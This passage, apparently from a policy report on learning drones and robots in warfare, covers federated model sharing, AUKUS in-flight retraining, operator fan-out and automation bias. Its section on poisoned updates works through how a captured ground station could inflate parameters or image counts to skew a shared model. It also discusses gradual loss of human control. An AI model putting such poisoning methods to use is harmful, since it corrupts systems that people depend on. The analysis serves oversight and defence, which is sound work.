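| Soldier | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Radar | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Multiple rocket launcher | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Federated training recovered about nine-tenths of the benefit of pooling the images, without moving any of them. The losses were larger for radars and rocket launchers than overall, and an armed force might particularly want to find those targets.

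The team also limited each site's connection to 600 kilobits per second to roughly imitate a poor radio network. Accuracy barely changed, but training took 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 2 hours. Each site had to send and receive about 16 megabytes per round, which at that speed takes roughly three and a half minutes in each direction. This would be quick enough for an update between missions but too slow to help a drone that has just met something unfamiliar.

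The tests used four cloud servers in place of drones. The connections did not drop out, and people had labelled every image in advance. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that a larger fleet would have less reliable connections and more varied data. They measured detection, so their results do not show whether an operator would have had less to do.

### Scaleout's plans for drones

The Swedish company Scaleout is trying to bring federated learning to conflict zones. Scaleout (2024) announced that NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, had selected its project FEDAIR (Federated Aerial Intelligence for Recon). The company describes a system in which drones, operators' tablets and command posts update models on local data and send only the model updates to a central server.

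A Scaleout brochure, *Sovereign Edge AI Software*, goes further, claiming that a drone that loses its signal mid-mission keeps learning and that its updates merge automatically when it reconnects. That would be online learning, but the brochure does not explain where a disconnected drone would get reliable labels. It also describes a less ambitious product, a ground computer on which a unit selects, annotates and trains on its own images. Scaleout says it has tested this in live exercises with real drone feeds, but gives no accuracy figures.

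In June 2026 the company announced a partnership with AI Verse, a French firm that generates artificial images of battlefields. Because software creates each scene, it can also label every object without an analyst. The companies propose to train the first version of a model on artificial images, then improve it in the field through federated learning. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* relies on a company statement and notes that nobody has independently verified the improvements from AI Verse's images in Ukraine.

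Artificial images could save a lot of annotation work, particularly for vehicles that are hard to photograph. They help less with a threat that nobody has seen before, because someone must know what it looks like to generate images of it.

### Swapping whole models in the AUKUS trials

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have tried the third method, handing over finished models, under their AUKUS security partnership. Their trials are the clearest public example of armed forces changing a recognition model during a mission.

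The technology came from an earlier American and British project. In November 2022 the two countries sent 30 specialists to an exercise at Fort Irwin in California, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, or AFRL. The team collected data from drones and ground vehicles and retrained models on high-performance computers it had brought into the field. In December some of the specialists went to Salisbury Plain in England, where they used data from a swarm of British drones to retrain a model at a ground station, then updated the model on the drones in flight.

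The first AUKUS trial took place at Upavon, also in England, on 28 April 2023. More than 70 military staff, civilian staff and contractors took part, according to The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo*. Britain supplied Blue Bear Ghost drones and Australia supplied CT220s. The drones searched for targets including Challenger 2 tanks, Warrior fighting vehicles, self-propelled guns and a derivative of the Soviet BMP-1. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) lists two world firsts: "live retraining at the edge of models in flight", and the exchange and use of models on the three nations' drones.

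"At the edge" means near where the data is collected instead of in a distant data centre. The Australian release does not specify whether the computer was on the drone or beside the runway, but the earlier and later trials suggest that a team on the ground did the work. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* reports that, in a follow-up at the American exercise Project Convergence, an AUKUS AI team "retrained and deployed AI onto the platforms" while several nations' drones shared the same airspace. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) describes a core team on the ground working on models to detect targets for simulated strikes. An American official quoted there saw an advantage in no longer training only on US operational data.

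Soldiers were more directly involved in the next stage, the British Army's 2026 Warfighting Experiment. Troops from the three countries spent three weeks on Salisbury Plain and flew missions in the last week. Operators received areas to search and launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). Software divided the area among the drones, which scanned it and sent back images. The department says the models got better at spotting targets in woodland through repeated cycles of identification and confirmation, but it gives no scores. A scientist at the exercise said that the partners could retrain models in the field and exchange them quickly through common standards.

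The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) shows how much of this work people did. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards described feeding in images of battlefield objects as "a mammoth task". Drones from each of the three nations sent information to a national server, which passed it to the other two servers.

| Trial | Who retrained the models | Hardware | Who approved the upload |
|---|---|---|---|
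| Late 2022, US and UK | Joint team of specialists | Field computers and a ground station | Not named |
| April 2023, AUKUS | Not stated | "At the edge" | Not named |
| Project Convergence, AUKUS | AUKUS AI team | Not specified | Not named |
| 2026, AUKUS | Soldiers supplied images and engineers worked with them; the accounts don't say who ran the training | Not specified | Not named |

AFRL says its team had a test and evaluation process, so somebody probably checked the models. But there is no mention in these accounts of anyone with the authority to refuse an upload, or of how long a check took. The British Army reports that the three nations worked on common rules for what a swarm may do. Those rules could stay the same even if a new model changed what the swarm recognised as a tank.

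The increase from two drones to six is not evidence that learning saved labour. The accounts do not give the number of operators per drone, and software that divides up a search area could have made the increase possible without any retraining.

The UK government's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes ANVIL, a related British project built on AUKUS technology that lets soldiers develop their own recognition models and adapt them to new targets within 24 hours. The government says this reduces mental effort and saves operators time. If the soldiers who retrain the model are also the operators, the hours they spend retraining it must be subtracted from any time saved during missions.

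### Shared faults and poisoned updates

Machines that share a model also share its mistakes. Suppose a hundred drones each miss one launcher in fifty. If their errors were independent, about two of the hundred would miss any particular launcher, and the rest could find it. If all hundred carry the same model and it cannot recognise that launcher under a new kind of netting, every drone misses it, and sending another doesn't help. Both fleets could have the same average error rate, so a test that measures only the average would not reveal the difference.

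An enemy can also create faults deliberately by corrupting what a model learns, which is called poisoning. The simplest method is to use decoys, which requires no access to the network. If the decoys fool the analysts who label the footage, they enter the training set as real guns. With federated learning, an enemy who captured a ground station could send false parameters directly. In the three-site example, the smallest site normally moves the shared value very little. But if it reported 4.2 instead of 0.2, the shared value would jump from 0.5 to 0.9. It could also claim to hold 9,000 images instead of 100, which would give it 91% of the weight.

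The server could limit how far any site may move a parameter in one round. This would weaken the attack, but it would also hold back accurate updates. With a limit of 0.3, the small site that had seen the new launcher could pass on only half of its change, and the shared value would rise by 0.03 instead of 0.06. A real discovery and a false report can produce similar updates, and the server has no images to check them against.

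McMahan and colleagues considered corrupted updates beyond the scope of their work. Researchers still treat them as an open problem. *The 5th Workshop on Federated Learning for Computer Vision* (2026), for example, included a paper on a new poisoning attack against models that sites adapt during use.

Updates can also leak information. McMahan and colleagues note that, with some simple language models, an update reveals exactly which words a person typed. An intercepted military update might similarly reveal what a unit has been photographing. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend protections such as secure aggregation, in which the server receives only the combined result. In its basic form, though, secure aggregation would also prevent the server from detecting an abnormal update from one site.

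Sharing creates a different difficulty for supervisors. A crew that has flown the same drones for a month knows their common errors, such as mistaking farm trailers for launchers. The crew checks those alerts with extra care and trusts the others. Then the drones receive an update based on another unit's flights in another region. They stop flagging trailers but start missing launchers under tarpaulins. The crew made none of the corrections behind the change and may keep watching for the old mistake. If the drones had learned only from their own flights, the crew would at least have been present for the flights that changed them.

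### Staged release, local checks and rollback

Software developers deal with similar risks by releasing a new version to a few machines first. An armed force could load an update onto five drones out of a hundred and compare them with the rest. This works well for common faults, but rare ones are easy to miss. If a fault appears on one flight in a thousand, twenty trial flights have only about a 2% chance of revealing it, and it would take about 3,000 flights to have a 95% chance. A staged release is also slower, which takes away some of the appeal of learning in the field.

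Each unit could also test the update on recordings from its own area before loading it. The test should cover each type of target separately, because a model can improve overall and still get worse at one type. In the playing-card test, the shared model scored 0.77 overall, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for the two sites alone, but it was worse than one of them at recognising a particular symbol. Local tests need labelled local images, which the smallest units are least likely to have. AFRL's team also offered "model cards", which describe an algorithm's strengths and weaknesses so that users can choose between versions. A card that also listed what had changed could warn the crew about the tarpaulins.

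If an update still goes wrong, the unit can roll back to the previous version. Rollback does not remove the bad images or false parameters from the shared system, so the next round of training may bring the fault back. Drones out of radio contact will keep flying with the faulty model until they reconnect. To find them, the armed force needs a record of which version each machine is running and what data went into it. Scaleout says its platform keeps such a record and can cryptographically sign models. A signature can prove that a model came from the right server and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the training data was sound.

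All these checks are easier on the ground. Engineers can test a new model on recorded images before sending it to drones in flight, but the crew then has little time to learn what has changed. How much retesting each update needs is a separate problem for the people who certify the machines.

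## How could learning reduce the number of operators needed?

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Final report for LDRD project 11-0783* (2011), almost all military ground robots of the time were remote-controlled, and each took up an operator's full attention. The robots could keep a soldier out of danger, but they did not necessarily reduce the number of soldiers a task required. The Sandia team wanted robots that people would train and direct instead of drive.

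A machine that learns could save labour by needing help less often, or by needing less of an operator's time when it does need help. Most research focuses on reducing how often the machine needs help, mainly using data from the help that operators already give.

### Turning a takeover into a lesson

Suppose a small supply robot stops in front of a fallen branch. Its operator takes the controls, backs up, drives around the branch and hands control back. Learning from interventions makes use of those few seconds:

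1. The robot records what its cameras saw and what the operator did with the controls.
2. Engineers add the recording to the training data as a demonstration, an example of the right action.
3. They retrain the driving model so that similar images lead to similar commands.
4. They load the new model onto the whole fleet, and the next robot to meet a fallen branch drives around it without calling anyone.

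Recordings of good driving are a poor substitute for recordings of takeovers, because good drivers seldom get into situations they need to recover from. A robot that makes one small mistake may end up in a situation its training data didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. An older method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), addresses this by having an expert give the right action for situations the robot has reached, then retraining the robot on the enlarged dataset. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cautions that DAgger's mathematical guarantees depend on several assumptions and do not ensure good performance with limited data.

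If a person decides when to take over from a robot, that person has to watch it continuously, so each robot still needs its own operator. A robot can instead request help when a scene looks unfamiliar or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. One person can then serve several robots, provided that the robots can detect when they need help.

A recording shows what the operator did but not why. This matters little for the fallen branch, since the camera recorded everything the operator reacted to. But suppose a commander refuses a strike on a gun beside a tree because it could hit a friendly patrol, which appears on the commander's map but not in the drone's video. A model trained on the video and the refusal might learn that guns beside that kind of tree are not targets.

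### The Army's version

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army Researchers Teaching Robots to be More Reliable Teammates for Soldiers* (2018) describes a related method, which the laboratory developed with Carnegie Mellon University and tried on a small Clearpath Husky robot. A person drove the robot along a few example routes. Software then used inverse reinforcement learning to work out how much the driver valued being near roads, grass and buildings. This technique searches for a scoring rule under which the demonstrated route is the best available. The Husky learned to keep to the edge of a road and to move covertly by using buildings as cover.

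The controllers in DARPA's LINC programme learned how to carry out a driver's command, whereas the Husky learned something about what its driver wanted. Learning of that kind could replace more of the driver's work. Maggie Wigness, one of the researchers, said the method needed few enough demonstrations to suit learning in the field when a mission changed. Her colleague John Rogers suggested using it on the Army's planned Next Generation Combat Vehicle. If a soldier had to drive the vehicle remotely through unforeseen conditions, it could learn from the soldier to handle such conditions by itself.

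Rogers was describing a possible future use. The laboratory did not report how often the Husky needed help before and after training, or whether the method would let a unit assign fewer soldiers to its robots.

### Do robots need less help after retraining?

Civilian researchers have measured this, mostly with robot arms that handle objects on a table. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure called return on human effort (ROHE), which in simplified form is:

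ROHE = (M / N) × R / (1 + H)

Here N is the number of robots, M is the number of people supervising them, R is the number of tasks the fleet completes, and H is the total time people spend helping. The factor M / N converts the totals into output per robot and time per person. The 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps.

Suppose two people supervise ten robots, which complete 90 tasks with 29 units of help. The score is (2/10) × 90 / (1 + 29), or 0.6. If retraining lets the robots complete the same 90 tasks with 14 units of help, the score doubles to 1.2. But the score would also be 1.2 if the robots completed only 60 tasks with 9 units of help. The measure counts every failure equally. A warehouse might accept losing 30 tasks in exchange for needing less help, but an army would not if those losses included destroyed vehicles or attacks on the wrong target.

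Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with ten human supervisors on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robotic hand turning a cube. Software chose which robots got help, and the team's best rule put stuck robots first, then those uncertain what to do, then those at risk of getting stuck. The rules were scored on the robots' output relative to the time people spent helping them, and this one scored up to 8.8 times as high as the others. When the score rose during a run, output was growing faster than human time.

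The supervisors in the simulation were trained programs, not people. When two people helped four real robot arms push blocks over the internet, the new rule performed only slightly better than the alternatives. One reason is that a person may choose any of several equally good pushes, which makes the robot uncertain even when it needs no help. *Q-OIL* (2026) similarly finds that common simulated models of human intervention do not match how people intervene. Hoque and colleagues also assumed that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. They chose the ratio of ten robots to one supervisor themselves, so it does not show how many robots a person can manage.

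*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), partly funded by DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research, tested a system called Sirius-Fleet on 12 simulated tasks and ten real ones. The system predicts what a robot's cameras will see next and raises an alarm if the prediction resembles past failures or looks unfamiliar. A human operator watched every attempt in the first round but stepped in only after an alarm in the next two. The robots' success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% in the real tasks, while the success rate with help stayed above 95%.

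The number of alarms fell partly because the robots improved and partly because the software loosened its alarm threshold on tasks where people seldom intervened. If operators seldom intervened because they were missing mistakes, this rule would make alarms rarer just when they were most needed. The study had only five operators, and its tasks were slow enough for a person to correct an error easily. Liu and colleagues warn that faster tasks could be harder, and a diving drone moves much faster than the robot arms in the study.

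*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of interventions. Its software compares each of the robot's attempts with human demonstrations and sends a help request when the two differ too much. Requests enter a queue, and the first goes to an idle operator. The robot can also back up to an earlier point in the task while a person puts the objects back in place. The tasks were pouring marbles, hanging a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel.

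Over three rounds of attempts, with retraining in between, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points. The rate for Sirius, an earlier method that needs a person watching full-time, fell by 8.8 points. ARMADA began with more interventions than Sirius because its operators also had to reset the scene, so it had more room to improve.

The alarms averaged nearly 95% accuracy across the four tasks in one comparison, but in another, on hanging the mug, they missed about 22% of failures and went off in about 18% of successful attempts. If an alarm misses a failure, a person serving ten robots probably won't catch it, though someone watching only one could.

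Yu and colleagues also ran the towel-folding robots in parallel. With three robots instead of one, the system collected more than twice as much intervention data in the same time. The extra data helps training, but collecting it kept the operators busier. Even if each robot needs help less often, an operator's workload will not fall if the unit adds robots to fill the time.

Some newer systems need fewer corrections. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), people trained the robots at first, and the robots then improved without further demonstrations or takeovers. When one robot failed, the software searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and gave those moments more weight in training. With 96 robots learning to package phones, failures fell from 25 in 120 trials to 2. People still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the workspace.

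Learning can also be quick. *SOP* (2026) reports that after three hours of training, four robots sharing their experience succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for one robot. The system in *Training in Deployment* (2026) can return an updated model to the robot between attempts in the same session, so a takeover can soon affect what the robot does.

These results are good evidence that learning can reduce human interventions when a task repeats and a person can easily tell whether it went well. They are weaker evidence that it would do so in war, where an enemy has reason to change the task as soon as the robots get good at it.

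### How many machines can one operator run?

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can run at once. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. The formula is:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an operator spends 30 seconds on each contact with a drone, which can then fly unattended for 60 seconds (its neglect time). The operator can attend to two other drones in that time, so the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can handle, is 60 / 30 + 1 = 3. If learning raises the neglect time to 270 seconds, the fan-out rises to 270 / 30 + 1 = 10. A robot that needs constant steering, like those in the Sandia report, has a neglect time of zero and a fan-out of 1.

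The same change cuts each drone's share of the operator's attention from a third to a tenth. The operator looks at each drone for 30 seconds in turn, so each one goes unobserved for one minute at a time with three drones and for four and a half minutes with ten. The drone may fly just as well during that time, but the operator is less likely to notice a farm vehicle pulling up beside the target.

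Neglect time also depends on what performance a commander considers acceptable. A unit could raise its fan-out without any learning by tolerating more missed targets or lost drones. A higher fan-out is therefore evidence of better machines only if the commander's standard has stayed the same.

### When several machines call at once

The formula assumes that machines take turns. In practice, calls come at irregular times, and a drone may have to wait while the operator helps another. The table keeps the average contact at 30 seconds but assumes that the lengths of contacts and the gaps between them vary randomly, following exponential distributions. A standard queueing model for one operator gives the waiting times.

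| Average neglect time | Fan-out | Each machine's share of the operator's time | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1 | 100% | None |
| 60 seconds | 3 | 33% | 24 seconds |
| 270 seconds | 10 | 10% | 61 seconds |
| 570 seconds | 20 | 5% | 93 seconds |

With ten drones, about 78% of calls would come while the operator was already busy. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel about 1.7 kilometres during the average wait of about a minute. Running five drones instead of ten would cut the average wait to 16 seconds. A unit that needs quick answers may therefore get only half the fan-out that the formula predicts.

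The calculation also assumes that drones need help independently of one another, but drones running the same model share its weaknesses. If all ten called at once, the last would wait four and a half minutes. Fleet learning would make calls rarer but could make the remaining ones more likely to arrive together.

Operators can shorten the queue by sharing a pool of machines, as in ARMADA, because one may be free when another is busy. But the operator who responds may not know what the machine has been doing, and catching up adds to the interaction time and lowers the fan-out.

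### Why hard cases set the minimum

Learning tends to remove common problems first, since those produce the most training examples. The problems that remain are rarer and often take longer to solve. Suppose that in every hour of flight, a drone needs an operator's help with ten routine problems that take 30 seconds each and one difficult problem that takes five minutes. That takes ten minutes of an operator's time, so one operator can run six drones.

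Retraining then removes nine of the ten routine contacts. The number of interventions falls by 82%, from 11 an hour to 2, but the operator's time falls by only 45%, from 600 seconds to 330. Fan-out rises from 6 to about 11. Removing the last routine contact would raise it to 12, and after that, further improvement in routine flying would save no more operator time.

Even 12 drones per operator is optimistic, because if each drone spends a twelfth of its time in a difficult case, two or more will need help at once about a quarter of the time. If a difficult case could not wait, the unit would need a second operator, which would bring it back to six drones per person. The second operator might have nothing to do for much of the mission, so the average workload would make the post look unnecessary.

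More training may do little for the difficult cases. Some are so rare that the fleet has only a few examples to learn from, and others arise from limits on what the machine can perceive. After retraining, ARMADA's robots still misjudged the rotation of a mug or the depth of their grip, and Yu and colleagues concluded that corrections alone could not fully fix these errors. The refusal made to protect a friendly patrol is even harder to learn from, because the drone never had the relevant information. Better sensors or a link to the commander's map might help with some of these cases, but those are changes to the equipment rather than learning.

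### Could many small delegations add up?

A commander may have good reasons to move from three drones per operator to ten. The drones need less help, the success rate has held up, and the enemy may be doing the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many reasonable decisions to delegate could together cause people to lose their influence over society, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

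Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately influence them, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human labour and thought. If AI replaced that labour and thought, people would lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate influence would weaken too. Competition would push everyone towards replacing people, since organisations that kept people in their roles would lose to those that didn't. Losing influence in one area would also weaken it in others, for instance when companies that profit from AI use their wealth to shape the laws about it. The researchers think the loss could be permanent.

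One of their mechanisms applies closely to staffing. When people expect machines to take over a task, they invest less in training humans to do it, which makes the machines more necessary. An armed force that expected fan-out to reach ten might train fewer operators before fan-out had risen that far. If it then stayed below ten, the force would have too few operators.

An armed force that needs thousands of operators needs their cooperation, so they have some power to refuse an order. That power would shrink as their numbers fell. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, apply the idea of gradual disempowerment to military systems. They expect leaders in an arms race to conclude that AI is faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators and should replace them. Operations would then become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully.

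As an example of what could be lost, Fujimoto and Benz cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Procedure required him to notify his leaders, but he correctly judged that the warning was false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' alarm. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could allow this kind of disobedience. The case is a strong argument for keeping someone who has the authority and knowledge to doubt a machine. It is weaker evidence about how many operators a force needs, since one officer was enough to catch the error.

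Some writers who favour military AI support the argument about competition. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the adoption of AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength. But they also want armed forces to integrate AI into command carefully, and list meaningful human control among the difficult problems still to solve. Pressure to adopt AI weapons therefore becomes pressure to remove people only if a force with fewer people in the process fights better, which may not be true if its machines often attack the wrong targets.

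A more basic difficulty is that nobody has defined gradual disempowerment precisely enough to test it in an armed force. Fujimoto and Benz accept this and call for research to develop a formal framework. They suggest that once the concept is clearer, long-term studies might detect a loss of control before the worst effects arrive. An operator who moves from three drones to ten gives each drone less attention, which looks like a loss of influence. But if the operator still sets the search area, the permitted targets and the conditions for stopping, ten machines instead of three now carry out that person's intentions. Without a definition, no measurement could settle whether the operator has lost power or gained it.

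*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. For drones, this would mean that neglect time keeps rising and the difficult cases eventually disappear. If progress stalls at those cases, the number of operators per machine will stop falling too.

### Does human judgement become more important?

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war, argue that AI makes people more important in war. Prediction here means using available data to fill in missing information, such as the probability that a shape under the trees is a gun. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as how much risk to a nearby farm is acceptable in order to destroy the gun. In their account, AI makes prediction easier, so armed forces use more of it, and every prediction that might lead to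 an attack calls for judgement. An operator would face more of these decisions with ten drones searching for guns than with three.

This argument holds only if machines cannot also supply the judgement. Kulveit and colleagues accept that earlier technologies took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex work. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but a person has to know what to calculate. They expect AI to be different because it can increasingly do both kinds of work.

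Each time an operator approves or refuses a strike, the system can record the decision and use it to train a model to predict the next one. If the predictions were usually right, an armed force might start to treat the operator's judgement as something software can predict. This would work best for decisions that recur often and depend only on what the sensors record. It would work badly when the reason for a refusal was missing from the data, such as an operator's knowledge that a friendly patrol was nearby, or when a government had changed its mind about what risks to accept.

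Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on the premise that people have influence largely because institutions need their work. If laws or chains of command could preserve that influence by themselves, a smaller workforce would not necessarily reduce human control. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is reassuring only if armed forces give people the time and authority to exercise their judgement. Judgement could become more important while fewer people exercised it, and an operator with ten drones would have more decisions to make than one with three, and less time for each.

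## Could supervision weaken while people remain formally in charge?

An armed force could increase the number of drones per operator from three to ten and still say truthfully that a person supervises every drone. But the operator might no longer be able to judge what a drone is doing and change the outcome in time.

The United States told United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who approves strikes by reflex "would be exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

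### What a supervisor needs

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) argues that a person formally in the loop must also be able to understand the system, monitor it in real time, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the result. For the crew whose drone is hunting an artillery gun, this means five conditions must hold.

| Condition | What the crew need | How it can fail with someone at the console |
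|---|---|---|
| Information | A view of the target and its surroundings | The screen shows a close-up of the gun and leaves out the farmhouse beside it |
| Time | Enough seconds to look, decide and act | The drone flags the gun eight seconds before its dive, while the operator is helping another drone |
| Understanding | Knowledge of what the drone tends to get right and wrong | The crew trust it on launchers because last month's version rarely missed one |
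| Authority | Permission to refuse or stop | Orders tell the crew to approve every match above a set score |
| A working link | A stop command that arrives before it is too late | Jamming blocks the signal after the operator presses "abort" |

Supervision fails if any of the five conditions is missing. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only 77% of the time.

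Failures of authority are easy to overlook because they happen above the operator. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Better training for operators would not prevent the resulting errors, because they would come from senior officers' decisions.

### Following advice that is wrong

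Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by shape and practised five times with feedback. They then classified ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a teammate then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The experimenters described the teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.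 They chose at random whether its suggestion was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a little knowledge making people overconfident and more knowledge teaching them where AI fails. The 16% figure is less certain than the others because few participants were near the top of the scale. Some people may also have been right to change their answers, since the advice could be correct.

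In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could always find the right answer by checking the picture against a guide. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the young members of the public 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the teammate as thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to the young members of the public.

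This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training was the cause. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets already knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds. The model adjusts for such differences, but there may be others.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. The cadets' figure probably overstates their distrust, because it may count them as rejecting the AI's advice when they kept a first answer that the AI had confirmed. The number of trials is about what the study's design would produce if those cases were included.

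The experiment could not measure failures to act when the machine gives no alarm. Those failures may matter more for an operator who has ten drones and spends much of the mission waiting for alarms.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less reassuring result. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and finally the participant chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random and disagreed with the participant half the time. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were right.

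| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People followed the robot even though it had introduced itself as fallible. Those who changed their answers had been less sure of them at first than those who did not. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting, and they did not recruit trained operators.

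Much of the difference from the West Point result probably comes from whether participants could check the advice. The cadets could compare the aircraft with the guide, but Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that was no longer on the screen. The percentages also measure different things, because the West Point estimate includes wrong advice that matched a cadet's own mistake. Even so, the comparison suggests that operators need a way to verify recommendations, and that a warning about errors is a poor substitute.

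More reliable machines may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software misidentifies ten targets in a hundred and an alert operator catches eight of those errors, so two get through. Learning then cuts the software's errors to two in a hundred, but the operator has come to trust it and catches only one error in five. The software now makes 80 percent fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 20 percent, from 2 to an average of 1.6.

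Advice can also influence moral decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a command simulation with either a humanoid robot or a human as adviser. After the cadets chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war, their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths. About half changed their answers (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answers.

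The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. But it complicates the idea that machines will predict while people judge. If the same system makes the prediction and recommends a response, the operator's judgement may not be an independent check.

### Losing track and losing practice

An operator who doubts a machine must still know enough about the mission to take over. This requires situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automating decisions affects situation awareness. They gave people a navigation task with an expert system, software that recommends decisions, and then made it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower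 decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness had most likely fallen because people were passively taking in information instead of working through the problem. Operators lost less awareness when they kept more control.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had thirty people work on a simulated control task in which they or the computer did each step: monitoring displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Automating the last step helped performance most while the automation worked, but people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered less well when it failed.

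A learning controller takes over the work of carrying out the driver's decisions. Without one, the robot with the slipping track would have felt sluggish to the driver on every turn. By compensating for the slip, the controller saves the driver work but also removes a warning that something is wrong. The displays that DARPA planned could restore some of that information if the driver reads them.

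Loss of skill is a slower problem. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, warns that operators may spend so long out of the loop that they can no longer regain control when conditions exceed what the machine can handle. He also describes what the human factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum, in which better automation leaves people less able to take over from it. For skill loss, he relies on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge and gives no experiment measuring how quickly drone operators lose a skill or how much practice would preserve it.

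When drones learn in the field, the effect on operators' practice depends on staffing. Suppose each drone needs help with ten routine problems and one difficult one an hour, and retraining removes nine of the routine ones. An operator who still runs six drones then handles six routine problems an hour instead of 60, and gets far less practice at ordinary flying. If the unit gives that operator 11 drones, the operator handles 11 difficult problems an hour instead of six, and may get better at emergencies. But the force then needs fewer operators, and anyone who joins later has fewer easy problems to learn on.

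Simulators could give crews some of the missing practice, but this training would use some of the hours that the machine's learning had saved. The simulators would also have to reproduce the failures of the machine the crew currently operates.

### The record of air defence

Warship crews have used highly automatic weapons for decades. Schraagen describes the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, guns developed in the 1970s as a last defence against incoming missiles. After a crew member switches one on, it searches for, tracks and fires at anything that matches a set profile, such as a certain speed and angle of approach. It will fire at a friendly aircraft that fits the profile. Operators set the limits, watch the weapon in real time and can physically disable it.

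The Patriot missile system shows how such an arrangement can fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the systems that track aircraft and distinguish friends from enemies. An automated aid made the initial error. People were formally in charge, but established practice in their units favoured the automatic settings and had taught them to start by trusting the machine.

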